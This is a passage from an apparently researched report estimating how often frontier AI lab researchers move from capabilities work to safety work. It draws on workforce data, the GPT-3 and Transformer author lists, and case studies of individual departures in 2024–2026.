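SignalFire avoided the censoring problem by including only people hired at least two years earlier, so everyone had time to complete the two years. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) instead describes the 80% as a rate for employees hired over the last two years. A figure calculated that way would make retention look better than it is, because it would include people hired the month before, almost all of whom would still be there.

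Retention rates put an upper limit on how many new employees can have switched to safety work by leaving their company. If 33% of OpenAI's new employees left within two years, no more than 33% can have switched this way in that time. The limit is 20% for Anthropic and 22% for DeepMind.

Combining SignalFire's figure for DeepMind with Zeki's data on destinations gives a tighter limit. If 22% of staff leave within two years and 40% of leavers go somewhere other than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, then about 9% of staff (0.22 × 0.40) leave for other destinations in that time. The share who go to safety organisations outside the labs must be smaller, probably much smaller, because the 9% also includes people who join startups and technology companies. The calculation is rough because SignalFire's data covers all staff in 2023 and 2024, whereas Zeki's covers technical staff in 2025 and 2026.

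The two ceilings rule out a large fraction of a lab's whole workforce leaving for safety work within two years, but they don't limit p, which concerns only the people who join intending to switch. If only one employee in ten had that intention, all of them could leave for safety work within two years without exceeding even Anthropic's 20% ceiling. The ceilings also exclude internal transfers, because people who transfer remain employees.

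SignalFire's retention figures also cover all staff, not just researchers. Its *State of Talent Report* (June 2026) estimates that recruiting and HR staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at six frontier labs, finance staff 5.1% and lawyers 2.3%. At twelve large technology companies, about 9% of engineers leave each year, compared with about 13% of designers and sales staff. If the labs follow the same pattern, researchers stay longer than the overall retention figures suggest, which would lower the ceilings.

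The 2026 report doesn't update the retention figures or show where leavers went. It divides lab staff by business function, with no category for safety. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, repeats the 2025 figures in a later article and adds its own ranking of where the labs recruit from, with Google first for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranking covers moves into the labs, but calculating a switching rate requires data on where people go afterwards.

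SignalFire also reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire explains the second figure partly by DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team, which suggests that it compared the number of people moving in each direction rather than each engineer's chance of moving. The ratios also don't measure how many of the engineers who moved wanted to do safety work. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's appeal to autonomy, flexible working and Claude's popularity among developers.

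Revelio Labs, another workforce-data firm, supplies academics with job histories on a far larger scale. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They classified each job as AI or non-AI by searching its title and description for AI-related keywords, and counted moves between companies from 2010 to 2022.

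They labelled jobs instead of people, which suits the study of switching because a person's category can change during a career. By contrast, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used about 460 million of Revelio's records for the United States and classified anyone with a matching title or description as AI talent, a group of about 1.2 million people. A permanent label is fine for studying how AI skills spread between companies, but it would hide a move from capabilities to safety.

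The keywords are the main obstacle. A pretraining engineer and an alignment researcher would probably both match the AI list, so a switch between those roles would appear as a move from one AI job to another. A researcher who went into policy might match no keyword and appear to have left the field. Li and colleagues also used only the old job to assign each move to the AI network. This suited their purpose, but it means their counts don't show what kind of work people moved into.

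Several of their other choices would remove switches altogether:

- They counted only moves between companies with different ultimate parents, which excludes transfers inside a lab and moves between DeepMind and the rest of Google.
- They kept only moves between companies with headquarters in the same market, so a move from an American lab to a British organisation would drop out.
- Their data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared and the competition for AI researchers took off.

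The resulting network is also very broad, with JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors among its ten most central American companies. These choices are reasonable for a study of how AI workers move around the economy. A researcher with access to the underlying records could adapt the method to study moves into safety work, but would need a second set of keywords for that work, a list of safety organisations, and a manual check of doubtful cases.

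Live Data Technologies also tracks job changes from public information. Yurieff's *U.S. TikTok Employees Flee to Meta, Google* used its data to show that nearly one in ten people who left TikTok's American workforce went to Meta. The firm could presumably produce the same breakdown for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does not appear to have published one. None of the published figures from these four firms separate safety roles from other technical work.

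### What someone could build on

A commercial contact list may be the easiest starting point. *Former Frontier AI Lab Employees* is a data vendor's advertisement for more than 2,600 records of people who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Mistral or Cohere. Each record includes a career history, current employer, current title and job function. The vendor sells the list to recruiters, investors and companies looking for customers, so it has little reason to distinguish alignment researchers from other former employees.

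Someone could remove the product and sales staff, draw 300 names at random from the rest, and classify each person's old and new jobs. If 15 of the 300 had gone from capabilities work to safety work, the estimate would be 5%, with a sampling error range of roughly 3% to 8%. That would be a share of leavers, like the 7.5% in the invented cohort, so calculating a share of all researchers would also require an estimate of how many leave. The vendor says these people moved to new roles "across the industry", so the list might underrepresent those who went into government or stopped working.

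In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. The largest group, 218 people, came from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Preliminary results suggested that about 80% were working in AI safety.

Clay started with people who had mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, used AI tools to extract details of their careers, and personally judged whether each one now worked in AI safety. The method is simple enough to copy for a study of switching, which would start with capabilities staff at particular labs on a particular date and would have to classify their old jobs as well as their new ones.

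The same caveats would apply. Clay estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. If 80% of profiled alumni work in safety and the rest are unknown, the figure for all alumni could be from 40% to 90% if the profiles cover half, or from 27% to 93% if they cover a third. The extremes are unlikely, but people who have left the field may well be less inclined to advertise a safety fellowship, so the real figure is probably below 80%.

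Commenters were surprised that the share was so high, and one asked how Clay had defined work in AI safety. The reply was that there had been no formal definition, just "eyeballing it a bit". Clay calls the result directional rather than conclusive, and notes that MATS had found a similar share among its alumni. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the two groups overlap, and MATS may also have had trouble finding people who left the field.

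The dataset also has no fixed follow-up period. It includes both current participants and people who finished some time ago, and Clay lists retention after one, two and three years as an open question. If the 80% includes people still on a fellowship, it partly measures how recently they joined. A study of lab staff could avoid this by following people who were on staff on a set date several years ago.

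According to Clay's replies, about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, were working at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may have jobs in policy, security or operations, so this isn't a count of people who went from safety to capabilities work. But it shows that a hand-classified dataset can roughly distinguish between teams at the same employer, which none of the published figures from workforce-data firms does.

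Clay shares the raw data on request, but decides case by case because it contains personal information. A study of lab staff would face the same constraint. It would also benefit from having two people independently classify each career under a written rule. Careers they disagreed on could go into the doubtful group and be included in one version of the rate but not the other.

Jurowetzki and colleagues used published papers to study academics moving into industry. Papers are a better source than LinkedIn for this because they give an author's institution at a known date, even if the author never updates a profile. The researchers began with 786,118 AI papers and nearly 1.2 million author names, a number they considered implausibly high. Only 294,000 of those authors had more than one paper in the data. Restricting the analysis to people with a long enough record left 60,701, or about 5%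 of the original names, so their 8% rate applies to researchers who publish persistently.

Publications could reveal some switches that employment records miss, because the subject of a paper often shows whether its author was working on scaling or on alignment. A run of papers could therefore show an internal transfer even though the person's employer and job title stayed the same. It would also show moves in the other direction, and Jurowetzki and colleagues found a noticeable number of researchers going from industry to academia.

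Frontier labs have become more secretive. DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some sensitive papers on generative AI, according to Nolan, citing the Financial Times. Someone who stays in capabilities work may therefore stop publishing and disappear from the data, while someone who moves to a safety nonprofit will probably keep publishing. A rate of moves to safety work based only on people who kept publishing would then be too high, perhaps by a lot.

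One way to estimate the share of researchers who leave is to take the names on an old paper, published before the labs became so guarded, and trace everyone by whatever means are available. The share can be calculated because the group includes the people who stayed. Zeki did a simple version with the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and found that 13 had since left.

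According to the Financial Times, DeepMind had reassigned most of those authors within a year, some to projects related to its Gemini models and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion. A count of departures would miss these moves because they did not involve a change of employer.

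## Following one group: the authors of the GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. The paper appeared in May 2020 with 31 authors. About seven months later, several of them left OpenAI to start Anthropic, so if any group of capabilities staff switched to safety work at a high rate, it is probably this one.

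The GPT-3 author list, like the AlphaFold2 one, includes the people who stayed. It is a better sample than a collection of news stories because the authors signed it before anyone knew who would leave. The stories about Anthropic's founding cover only the people who left. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least nine colleagues. All of them joined Anthropic, so they can't be used to estimate what share of OpenAI's researchers left.

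Accounts also differ on who belongs in the group. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, a Salford Business School report on how the leading AI models came about, name eight people. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists seven co-founders. The GPT-3 paper's author list at least provides a starting group that isn't in dispute.

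The list also has gaps, because it covers one project rather than a whole staff. In a press statement also titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Amodei credited the 31 authors "and many others at OpenAI and elsewhere who provided support". Daniela Amodei worked on GPT-3 but isn't an author, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Jared Kaplan is an author but was reportedly a consultant to OpenAI, not an employee.

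### Who built the model

The paper ends with an unusually detailed account of what each author did. Six worked mainly on policy and ethics. Jack Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts and advised the other five. Sandhini Agarwal studied fairness, Ariel Herbert-Voss studied malicious use, and Gretchen Krueger edited the policy sections and tested them for weaknesses. Amanda Askell and Girish Sastry ran the human evaluations, which included asking people to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones.

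The other 25 built, trained or tested the model, or advised the people who did. Seven of them wrote the large-scale models and the training infrastructure, and six tuned OpenAI's computing clusters. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish applied scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more computing power and data. Only these 25 could switch from capabilities to safety work, so the share who switched is calculated out of 25.

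Sastry also helped write the software for testing the model on tasks, and counting him as a builder would bring the group to 26. Tom Henighan is counted as a builder but reportedly belonged to OpenAI's safety team at the time. The contributions section records what people did for this paper, which may not have been their main job.

### Where the traced authors went

Public sources are easy to find for the authors who helped found Anthropic. OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. *International Business Times* gives the latest positions of five authors. All five are among the seven co-founders who control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to Anthropic's shareholders. Fletcher and Khan also call Ben Mann a co-founder, though he isn't one of those seven.

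The evidence for Henighan and Askell is weaker. Commenters in an online forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, list both among the people leaving that winter, citing Askell's LinkedIn profile for her departure. A later commenter wrote that 90% of the people named in the thread went on to Anthropic.

Two more authors left OpenAI later. Fortune (2024) reported Ilya Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and he then co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Alec Radford had left by June 2025, according to *How the company that created modern AI accidentally created its biggest competitors* (2025), a personal blog post.

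| Author | Part in GPT-3 | First known move | Latest known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Designed and led the research | Left in December 2020, co-founded Anthropic | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Built the models, ran pretraining experiments | Co-founded Anthropic | Anthropic co-founder |
| Jared Kaplan | Applied scaling laws | Co-founded Anthropic | Anthropic co-founder |
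| Sam McCandlish | Led the analysis of scaling | Co-founded Anthropic | Anthropic co-founder |
| Ben Mann | Built the models, prepared training data | Joined Anthropic at its founding | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Wrote software for testing on tasks | Left around the end of 2020 for Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Argued early for scaling, advised | Co-led a safety team inside OpenAI | Co-founder of Safe Superintelligence |
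| Alec Radford | Prepared training data, advised | Left OpenAI by June 2025 | Unknown |
| Jack Clark | Led the analysis of ethical impacts | Co-founded Anthropic | Anthropic co-founder |
| Amanda Askell | Ran human evaluations | Left in early 2021 for Anthropic | Anthropic |

The remaining 21 authors, 17 of them builders, count as unknown here. Most probably have public profiles or later papers, but someone still has to look these up one by one.

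### Two counts, and very wide bounds

If Anthropic counts as a safety organization and taking any job there counts as a switch, six of the 25 builders (24%) switched. Clark and Askell also joined Anthropic, but they don't count because they weren't doing capabilities work.

The 24% rate is a lower bound, calculated as if nobody else switched. The upper bound is 100%, which would require that all 17 untraced builders switched, that Radford went into safety work, and that Sutskever's new company counts as a safety organization. It is that high because no traced builder is known to have stayed in capabilities work at OpenAI or moved to it elsewhere.

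If we count only safety roles, at any organization, Amodei is excluded because he runs the whole company. The other five builders at Anthropic are also unknown, because the sources don't describe their duties well enough to call their jobs mainly safety work.

Sutskever is the closest to a documented case. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, so he may have been an internal transfer. But OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of forming it, so he meets the one-year minimum suggested earlier only if his work at Safe Superintelligence also counts.

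| Rule | Documented switches | If no unknown switched | If every unknown switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any job at Anthropic counts | 6 of 25 | 24% | 100% |
| Only safety roles count | 0 of 25 | 0% | 96% |

Without the one-year minimum, counting Sutskever would raise the lower bound in the bottom row to 4%. Excluding Henighan because he already did safety work would lower the 24% figure to 21% (5 of 24).

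The truth is probably much closer to the lower bounds than to the upper ones, which are almost useless, because people are easier to trace if they did something newsworthy. Three of the four authors who ran the pretraining experiments went to Anthropic, and all three are easy to find because they helped found a famous company. None of the six who tuned the clusters has been traced. Until somebody traces everyone on the fixed list, the missing data will introduce the same bias as press reports.

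As a rough guess, about one of the 17 untraced builders would have switched if they did so at the invented cohort's 7% rate. If we count any job at Anthropic as a switch, and count Radford and Sutskever as not switching, the total would be 7 of 25, or 28%.

The sample would be small even if every author were traced. Six moves out of 25 would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 45% even if the decisions were independent, and they were not. Colleagues left together, within a few months, to start their own company. Had Amodei stayed, some of the other five would presumably have stayed too, so the number depends heavily on one decision. For the same reason, dividing the six moves by the number of years since 2020 would not give a meaningful annual rate.

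### Was joining Anthropic a switch?

OpenAI's announcement of Amodei's departure describes a new project by Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" that would probably involve less product development and more research. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, a service giving customers access to GPT-3. The announcement doesn't mention a dispute about safety, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished the group well and said he looked forward to working with them.

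Later accounts describe a sharper break. Fletcher and Khan write that the group left because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. A machine-written abstract of *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, *Financial Times*, 2021) attributes the split to tension between research and commercial interests after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Both explanations could be true, since members of the group may have objected to commercial pressure because they thought it made the work less safe.

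The move can reasonably be seen as a mass switch into safety work. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" when it raised its first $124 million. Its team had worked on GPT-3 and on early papers about accidents in AI systems and learning from human preferences. A year later it still had only about 40 people, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and it didn't release its assistant, Claude, until March 2023.

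The company has also produced a good deal of safety research. Fletcher and Khan cite its interpretability programme and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. They also regard its refusal in early 2026 to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude as a costly test of its commitments, though they aren't sure how much of the decision was principle and how much commercial positioning.

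There is also a case for calling Anthropic another frontier lab. In the same 2021 announcement, Amodei said its goal was research to "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Anthropic based its scaling strategy on the scaling research Kaplan had done at OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan conclude that the company intensified the race its founders had partly hoped to moderate.

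Anthropic (2026) filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* names OpenAI as Anthropic's most direct competitor.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that it won't slow down alone. He also thinks the independent trust that can elect most of Anthropic's directors looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of capabilities work, as his interview with 80,000 Hours showed, but these points concern what Anthropic told investors.

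The founders' earlier careers complicate both readings. Commenters in an online discussion, *Anthropic’s founding team consists of, specifically, people who formerly led safety*, disagree about whether to call Amodei OpenAI's former head of safety. He had led the safety team, but from 2018 until he left, according to his LinkedIn profile, he was director and then vice president of research, and led the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. One commenter thinks the safety label hides his main job in those last years, while another sees nothing false in it.

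Amodei started in safety, spent several years making models more capable, and used the experience and contacts to start Anthropic. If his work there is safety work, he is close to an ideal example of the career-capital plan. If Anthropic is mainly a capabilities company, he moved from safety to capabilities and stayed there.

The same ambiguity affects the break-even condition, and few other disagreements about classification would change both the size and the sign of an estimate. On the favourable reading, these six people spent their years at Anthropic on safety work, which was worth more because of what they had learned at OpenAI. On the unfavourable reading, they did further harm in those years, possibly more than before, since the group added a competitor.

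The moves of OpenAI's existing safety staff are also inconclusive. The company's main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split, and none of them appears to have gone to Anthropic. But Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability research, did go, along with Clark and other policy staff. Many of the engineers who left may also have cared about safety without having it in their job titles.

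This report defines a switch by role, so someone who leaves OpenAI's pretraining team for Anthropic's hasn't switched. The count by employer is still somewhat useful for Anthropic's earliest recruits, who joined a small research group with no product. It stops being useful for people who joined later, as the company grew and its business came to depend on the models they were improving.

### What *Pathways to AGI* claims about departures

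Fletcher and Khan claim more broadly that departures from OpenAI are "consistently weighted toward individuals with safety-research orientations", who go to Anthropic or to new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or come back. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that capabilities staff often switch to safety work, because many of the leavers might have been doing safety work already.

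Fletcher and Khan support the claim with a network of about 60 named people and 40 organizations, and with short accounts of well-known moves. They give no count of safety-minded and commercially minded leavers and don't explain how they sorted people into the two groups. They chose people with important leadership roles, so ordinary engineers are missing. They also don't compare the leavers with a full list of people who stayed, which they would need to do to show that any group was overrepresented among the departures.

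Some of Fletcher and Khan's own cases fit their account poorly. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded, drew heavily on people who had worked on post-training for GPT-4o, and Fletcher and Khan expect this concentration of knowledge to speed up capabilities work there. Three of those people later returned to OpenAI. This would support the idea that commercially minded people come back, but only if there is separate evidence that these three were commercially minded.

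Sutskever's case is also less clear than the pattern suggests. Fletcher and Khan place him among those who favoured caution, and his new company's stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. But according to Fortune, his public statement when he left seemed to suggest that safety concerns were not the reason.

Fletcher and Khan also make small errors with dates. They put Sutskever's departure in June 2024, a month after *Fortune* reported it. They also write that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years, although by their own dates Amodei stayed for nearly four and a half. These errors don't matter much to the argument, but they are a reason to check individual entries before using the network as data.

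The GPT-3 author list could provide a fairer test. The ten traced authors fit the claimed pattern reasonably well, since eight went to Anthropic and Sutskever went to Safe Superintelligence. But all ten left OpenAI, so their moves can't show whether people who left differ from those who stayed. Including the other 21 authors could allow that comparison, but someone would first have to establish where they went and what they had been working on.

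### The Transformer authors, and today's staffs

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Its eight authors all did the work at Google, and each helped to design, program or tune the model. None had a policy or ethics role, so all eight belong in the denominator when calculating the share who moved to safety work.

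Fletcher and Khan trace two of the eight. Ashish Vaswani left Google in November 2021 and co-founded Adept AI Labs, and later Essential AI. Noam Shazeer left in October 2021 to found Character.AI, then returned to Google DeepMind in August 2024. Neither moved to safety work, though Anthropic already existed when they left.

With the other six unknown, the bounds are 0% and 75%, which overlap almost entirely with those for GPT-3. So the two lists don't show that OpenAI's builders were more likely to switch than Google's. One event, the founding of Anthropic, accounts for every documented switch on the GPT-3 list except, arguably, Sutskever's.

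Neither list represents the people who work at frontier labs now. Zeki Data counts 20,900 technical staff, more than 800 times the number of GPT-3 builders. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue was $6.6 million per employee over the past twelve months and $33 billion in total over nine of those months, which implies that it averaged at least 5,000 employees over the year. Most of these people never worked on a project where 31 authors could share credit for the main result.

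The GPT-3 authors who left could start a competitive lab with $124 million and a recent breakthrough. By comparison, Anthropic had about $900 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases in 2026, mostly for computing. A pretraining engineer who leaves a frontier lab today will usually have to find an existing safety job, and probably won't have several close colleagues moving with them.

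## Researchers who left capabilities work and what they did next

Some researchers have left capabilities jobs because they were worried about AI, and some have taken up safety work, but these are often different people. A researcher can resign in protest and never take a safety job, or transfer to an alignment team without anyone outside the company noticing. Only a change of work counts as a move to safety, so a record of cases has to list protest resignations separately from new safety jobs.

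John Schulman, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh all left capabilities work, but as far as public sources show, none of them has yet done a full year of safety work.

### John Schulman

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and spent most of his time there on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. He also led much of ChatGPT's post-training. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, so his departure wasn't a protest. In February 2025 he joined Thinking Machines Lab.

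Schulman counts as having switched to safety work if any safety job qualifies, but not if the job must last at least a year. He switched in August 2024 and went back about six months later. The switch could also be dated to May 2024, when OpenAI put him in charge of its alignment research after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned, but he would still have spent only about nine months in safety work.

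Schulman's earlier job is also harder to classify than a pretraining job. Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, which also made ChatGPT a far better product. Fortune (2024) noted that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from people working on the safety of future, more general systems. On that view, Schulman had been close to safety work for years, so moving to Anthropic did not change his field much.

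Even if Schulman's move counts, it was worth much less than the switch in the break-even example. In that example, a year of safety work by someone with lab experience is worth 1.5, so six months would be worth 0.75, barely more than the 0.6 of harm from three years of capabilities work. Ten years of safety work would be worth 15. These numbers are hypothetical, and Schulman may have done a great deal in six months.

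### Jacob Coxon

Coxon is the clearest recent case of a capabilities researcher leaving over safety. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, his worries began at school, when he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI could escape human control. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, tried commodity trading, and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. He specialised in pretraining.

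He doesn't seem to have joined with a plan to switch. A former colleague described him to the newspaper as a "normal researcher", and he wasn't especially vocal about safety. A friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He noticed members of OpenAI's safety team leaving, but assumed that governments would slow AI down if they needed to.

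Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he chose the company for its reputation for putting safety first, but he continued to work on pretraining. As with the GPT-3 authors, his move is a switch to safety work only if any job at Anthropic counts as safety work.

The Free Press Journal reports that a week before resigning he arranged to move from training models to researching how to make them safer, while other accounts mention only that he considered a safety role. In his resignation post he described his three years at the two companies as pretraining research, which is consistent with both versions. A week would be too short to count as a move to safety work by any reasonable standard. But if the Free Press Journal is right, he had found a way to switch within the lab and decided that it wasn't enough.

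Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article that describes interviews he and others gave to New York Magazine, reports that he decided to leave after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. He recalled that some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation in time, let alone international cooperation. He also feared that one of the next models would come up with research ideas as good as a person's and need little human direction.

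He publicly criticized where the labs were heading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race to get there first. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners.

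By his own account in Huxiu, Coxon planned to stop taking part, resign and tell people why, and had no idea what he would do after that. *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he told the New York City Council on 5 October that frontier development may need to slow down. In November he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard (2026), that he planned to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in safety research. He said he would ideally do such research, but "there's not enough time for that", and only political action would slow the companies down.

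By November, Coxon had left capabilities work but had not yet switched to safety work. A campaigning job would count as a switch, but not under a definition limited to research. If a switch had to last at least a year, he couldn't count before late 2027.

That is also when he fears that highly dangerous AI systems could arrive. If he is right, his three years in pretraining would have about one year to benefit safety work. With n set to 1 in the break-even example, someone with a one-in-ten chance of getting safety work directly would need a 67% chance of switching to justify three years at a lab. For someone with an even chance of getting it directly, even a certain switch would not justify those years.

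### Shaya Zarkesh

Zarkesh left more quietly. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning for computer use, which trains a model to operate a computer as a person would, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. The first job was plainly capabilities work, and the second probably was too, although research infrastructure can also serve safety teams.

Zarkesh resigned around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he explained that he no longer felt confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

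He argues that people who believe Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify weakening a safety commitment to avoid falling behind. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also thinks that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

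Zarkesh offers rare testimony about value drift from someone who had done capabilities work. He writes that he didn't fully appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, which is close to what 80,000 Hours' Expert 1 describes. However, this is one person's memory, and he had spent the three months since leaving in hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Those conversations could presumably have shifted his views too, just as colleagues might inside a lab.

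His public letter counts as protest and advocacy, but he has no publicly known new job, so his case is not a documented switch to safety work.

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with recently "reallocating a substantial number of capabilities researchers towards safety". That claim may matter more for the switching rate than his own departure. Like Anthropic, he gives no number, and he doesn't say whether the moves are permanent. He had left the company three months earlier, so he may be relying on public statements or on former colleagues.

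According to Huxiu, Coxon said that Anthropic's employees call themselves "ants" and will quickly take lower-status or less interesting work if the mission calls for it. Such a culture would make it easy for staff to move from capabilities to safety work, and presumably just as easy to move back.

### The other departures of autumn 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic in late August, shortly before Coxon did. He joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, and later wrote that humanity may not survive the race to build machines much smarter than people. Hindustan Times reports that he had been on Anthropic's safety team, so he did not move from capabilities to safety work.

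David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI a month later was also a protest. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he led transparency work on the company's safety team. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* at length. In three and a half years, Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human error can't cause a disaster. Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction, so fear of losing control of AI is evidently not the only reason people leave over safety.

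Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who also left that autumn, had both worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Most people in the field would probably say they were already safety staff, though a strict reading of Expert 8's doubts about interpretability would make them borderline cases. Robert O'Callahan left that autumn too, and this report counts him as unknown.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Mowshowitz identifies them as safety researchers. They didn't choose to leave and weren't doing capabilities work, so their departures aren't evidence of researchers moving from capabilities to safety.

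New York Magazine's *What Would You Do If Your Employer Could Destroy the World?* (October 2026) brought together eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon, Jeff Wu, Pamela Mishkin, Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage. They left in different years and for different reasons, including, according to Huxiu, fear of losing control of AI, opposition to military work, and a belief that outsiders can do better research on unemployment and social change.

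Of those five, only Coxon went straight from capabilities work to public criticism. Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research team. Kokotajlo did governance research there and then started a group that forecasts how AI might develop. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later founded AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI companies. Wu started elsewhere at OpenAI, and his last team there was Superalignment. The remaining three interviewees have not been classified.

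Earlier press lists have the same slant. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* groups Coxon with Mrinank Sharma, Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic, and the other four had worked on safety or governance at OpenAI, although Sutskever had earlier spent years on capabilities. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, counts nine scientists besides Coxon who resigned and issued warnings. Counting names on such lists would mostly measure turnover among safety staff.

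Some people also leave safety work altogether. When Sharma resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he hoped to study for a poetry degree, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* names three others who had recently left Anthropic: the engineer Harsh Mehta, the scientist Behnam Neyshabur and the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro. All three appeared to be staying in or near the AI industry, and they attracted far less attention than Sharma.

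TIME reported that Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive, left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to start a new career trying to rein in the AI industry. If advocacy counts as safety work, he moved into it, but he wasn't a capabilities researcher.

### Two quieter cases

Jeff Wu may be the best example of a lasting switch to safety work, and he made it without leaving OpenAI. Huxiu reports that he spent six years at the company, worked on its Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. The GPT-3 paper lists a Jeffrey Wu among the seven people who implemented its large-scale models and training infrastructure. He appears to be the same person, since the paper came out during Wu's six years at OpenAI.

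By 2021 Wu was the first author of an OpenAI paper on summarising whole books with human feedback. The project tested how people could supervise a model on a task too long for them to check directly, a central problem in alignment. So he had probably transferred well before OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in 2023, and he easily meets a one-year minimum.

Wu, who does not appear in accounts of Anthropic's founders, also fills one of the 17 gaps in the record of GPT-3 builders. The documented total rises from six of 25 to seven (28%) if any job at Anthropic counts, and from none to one (4%) if only safety roles count.

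Wu's later departure from Anthropic shows that a switch may not resolve a researcher's concerns. According to Huxiu, he told New York Magazine that OpenAI justified building powerful AI by stressing its benefits and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the dangers and needed to believe that its competitors were evil. He thought both companies ended up building more capable AI.

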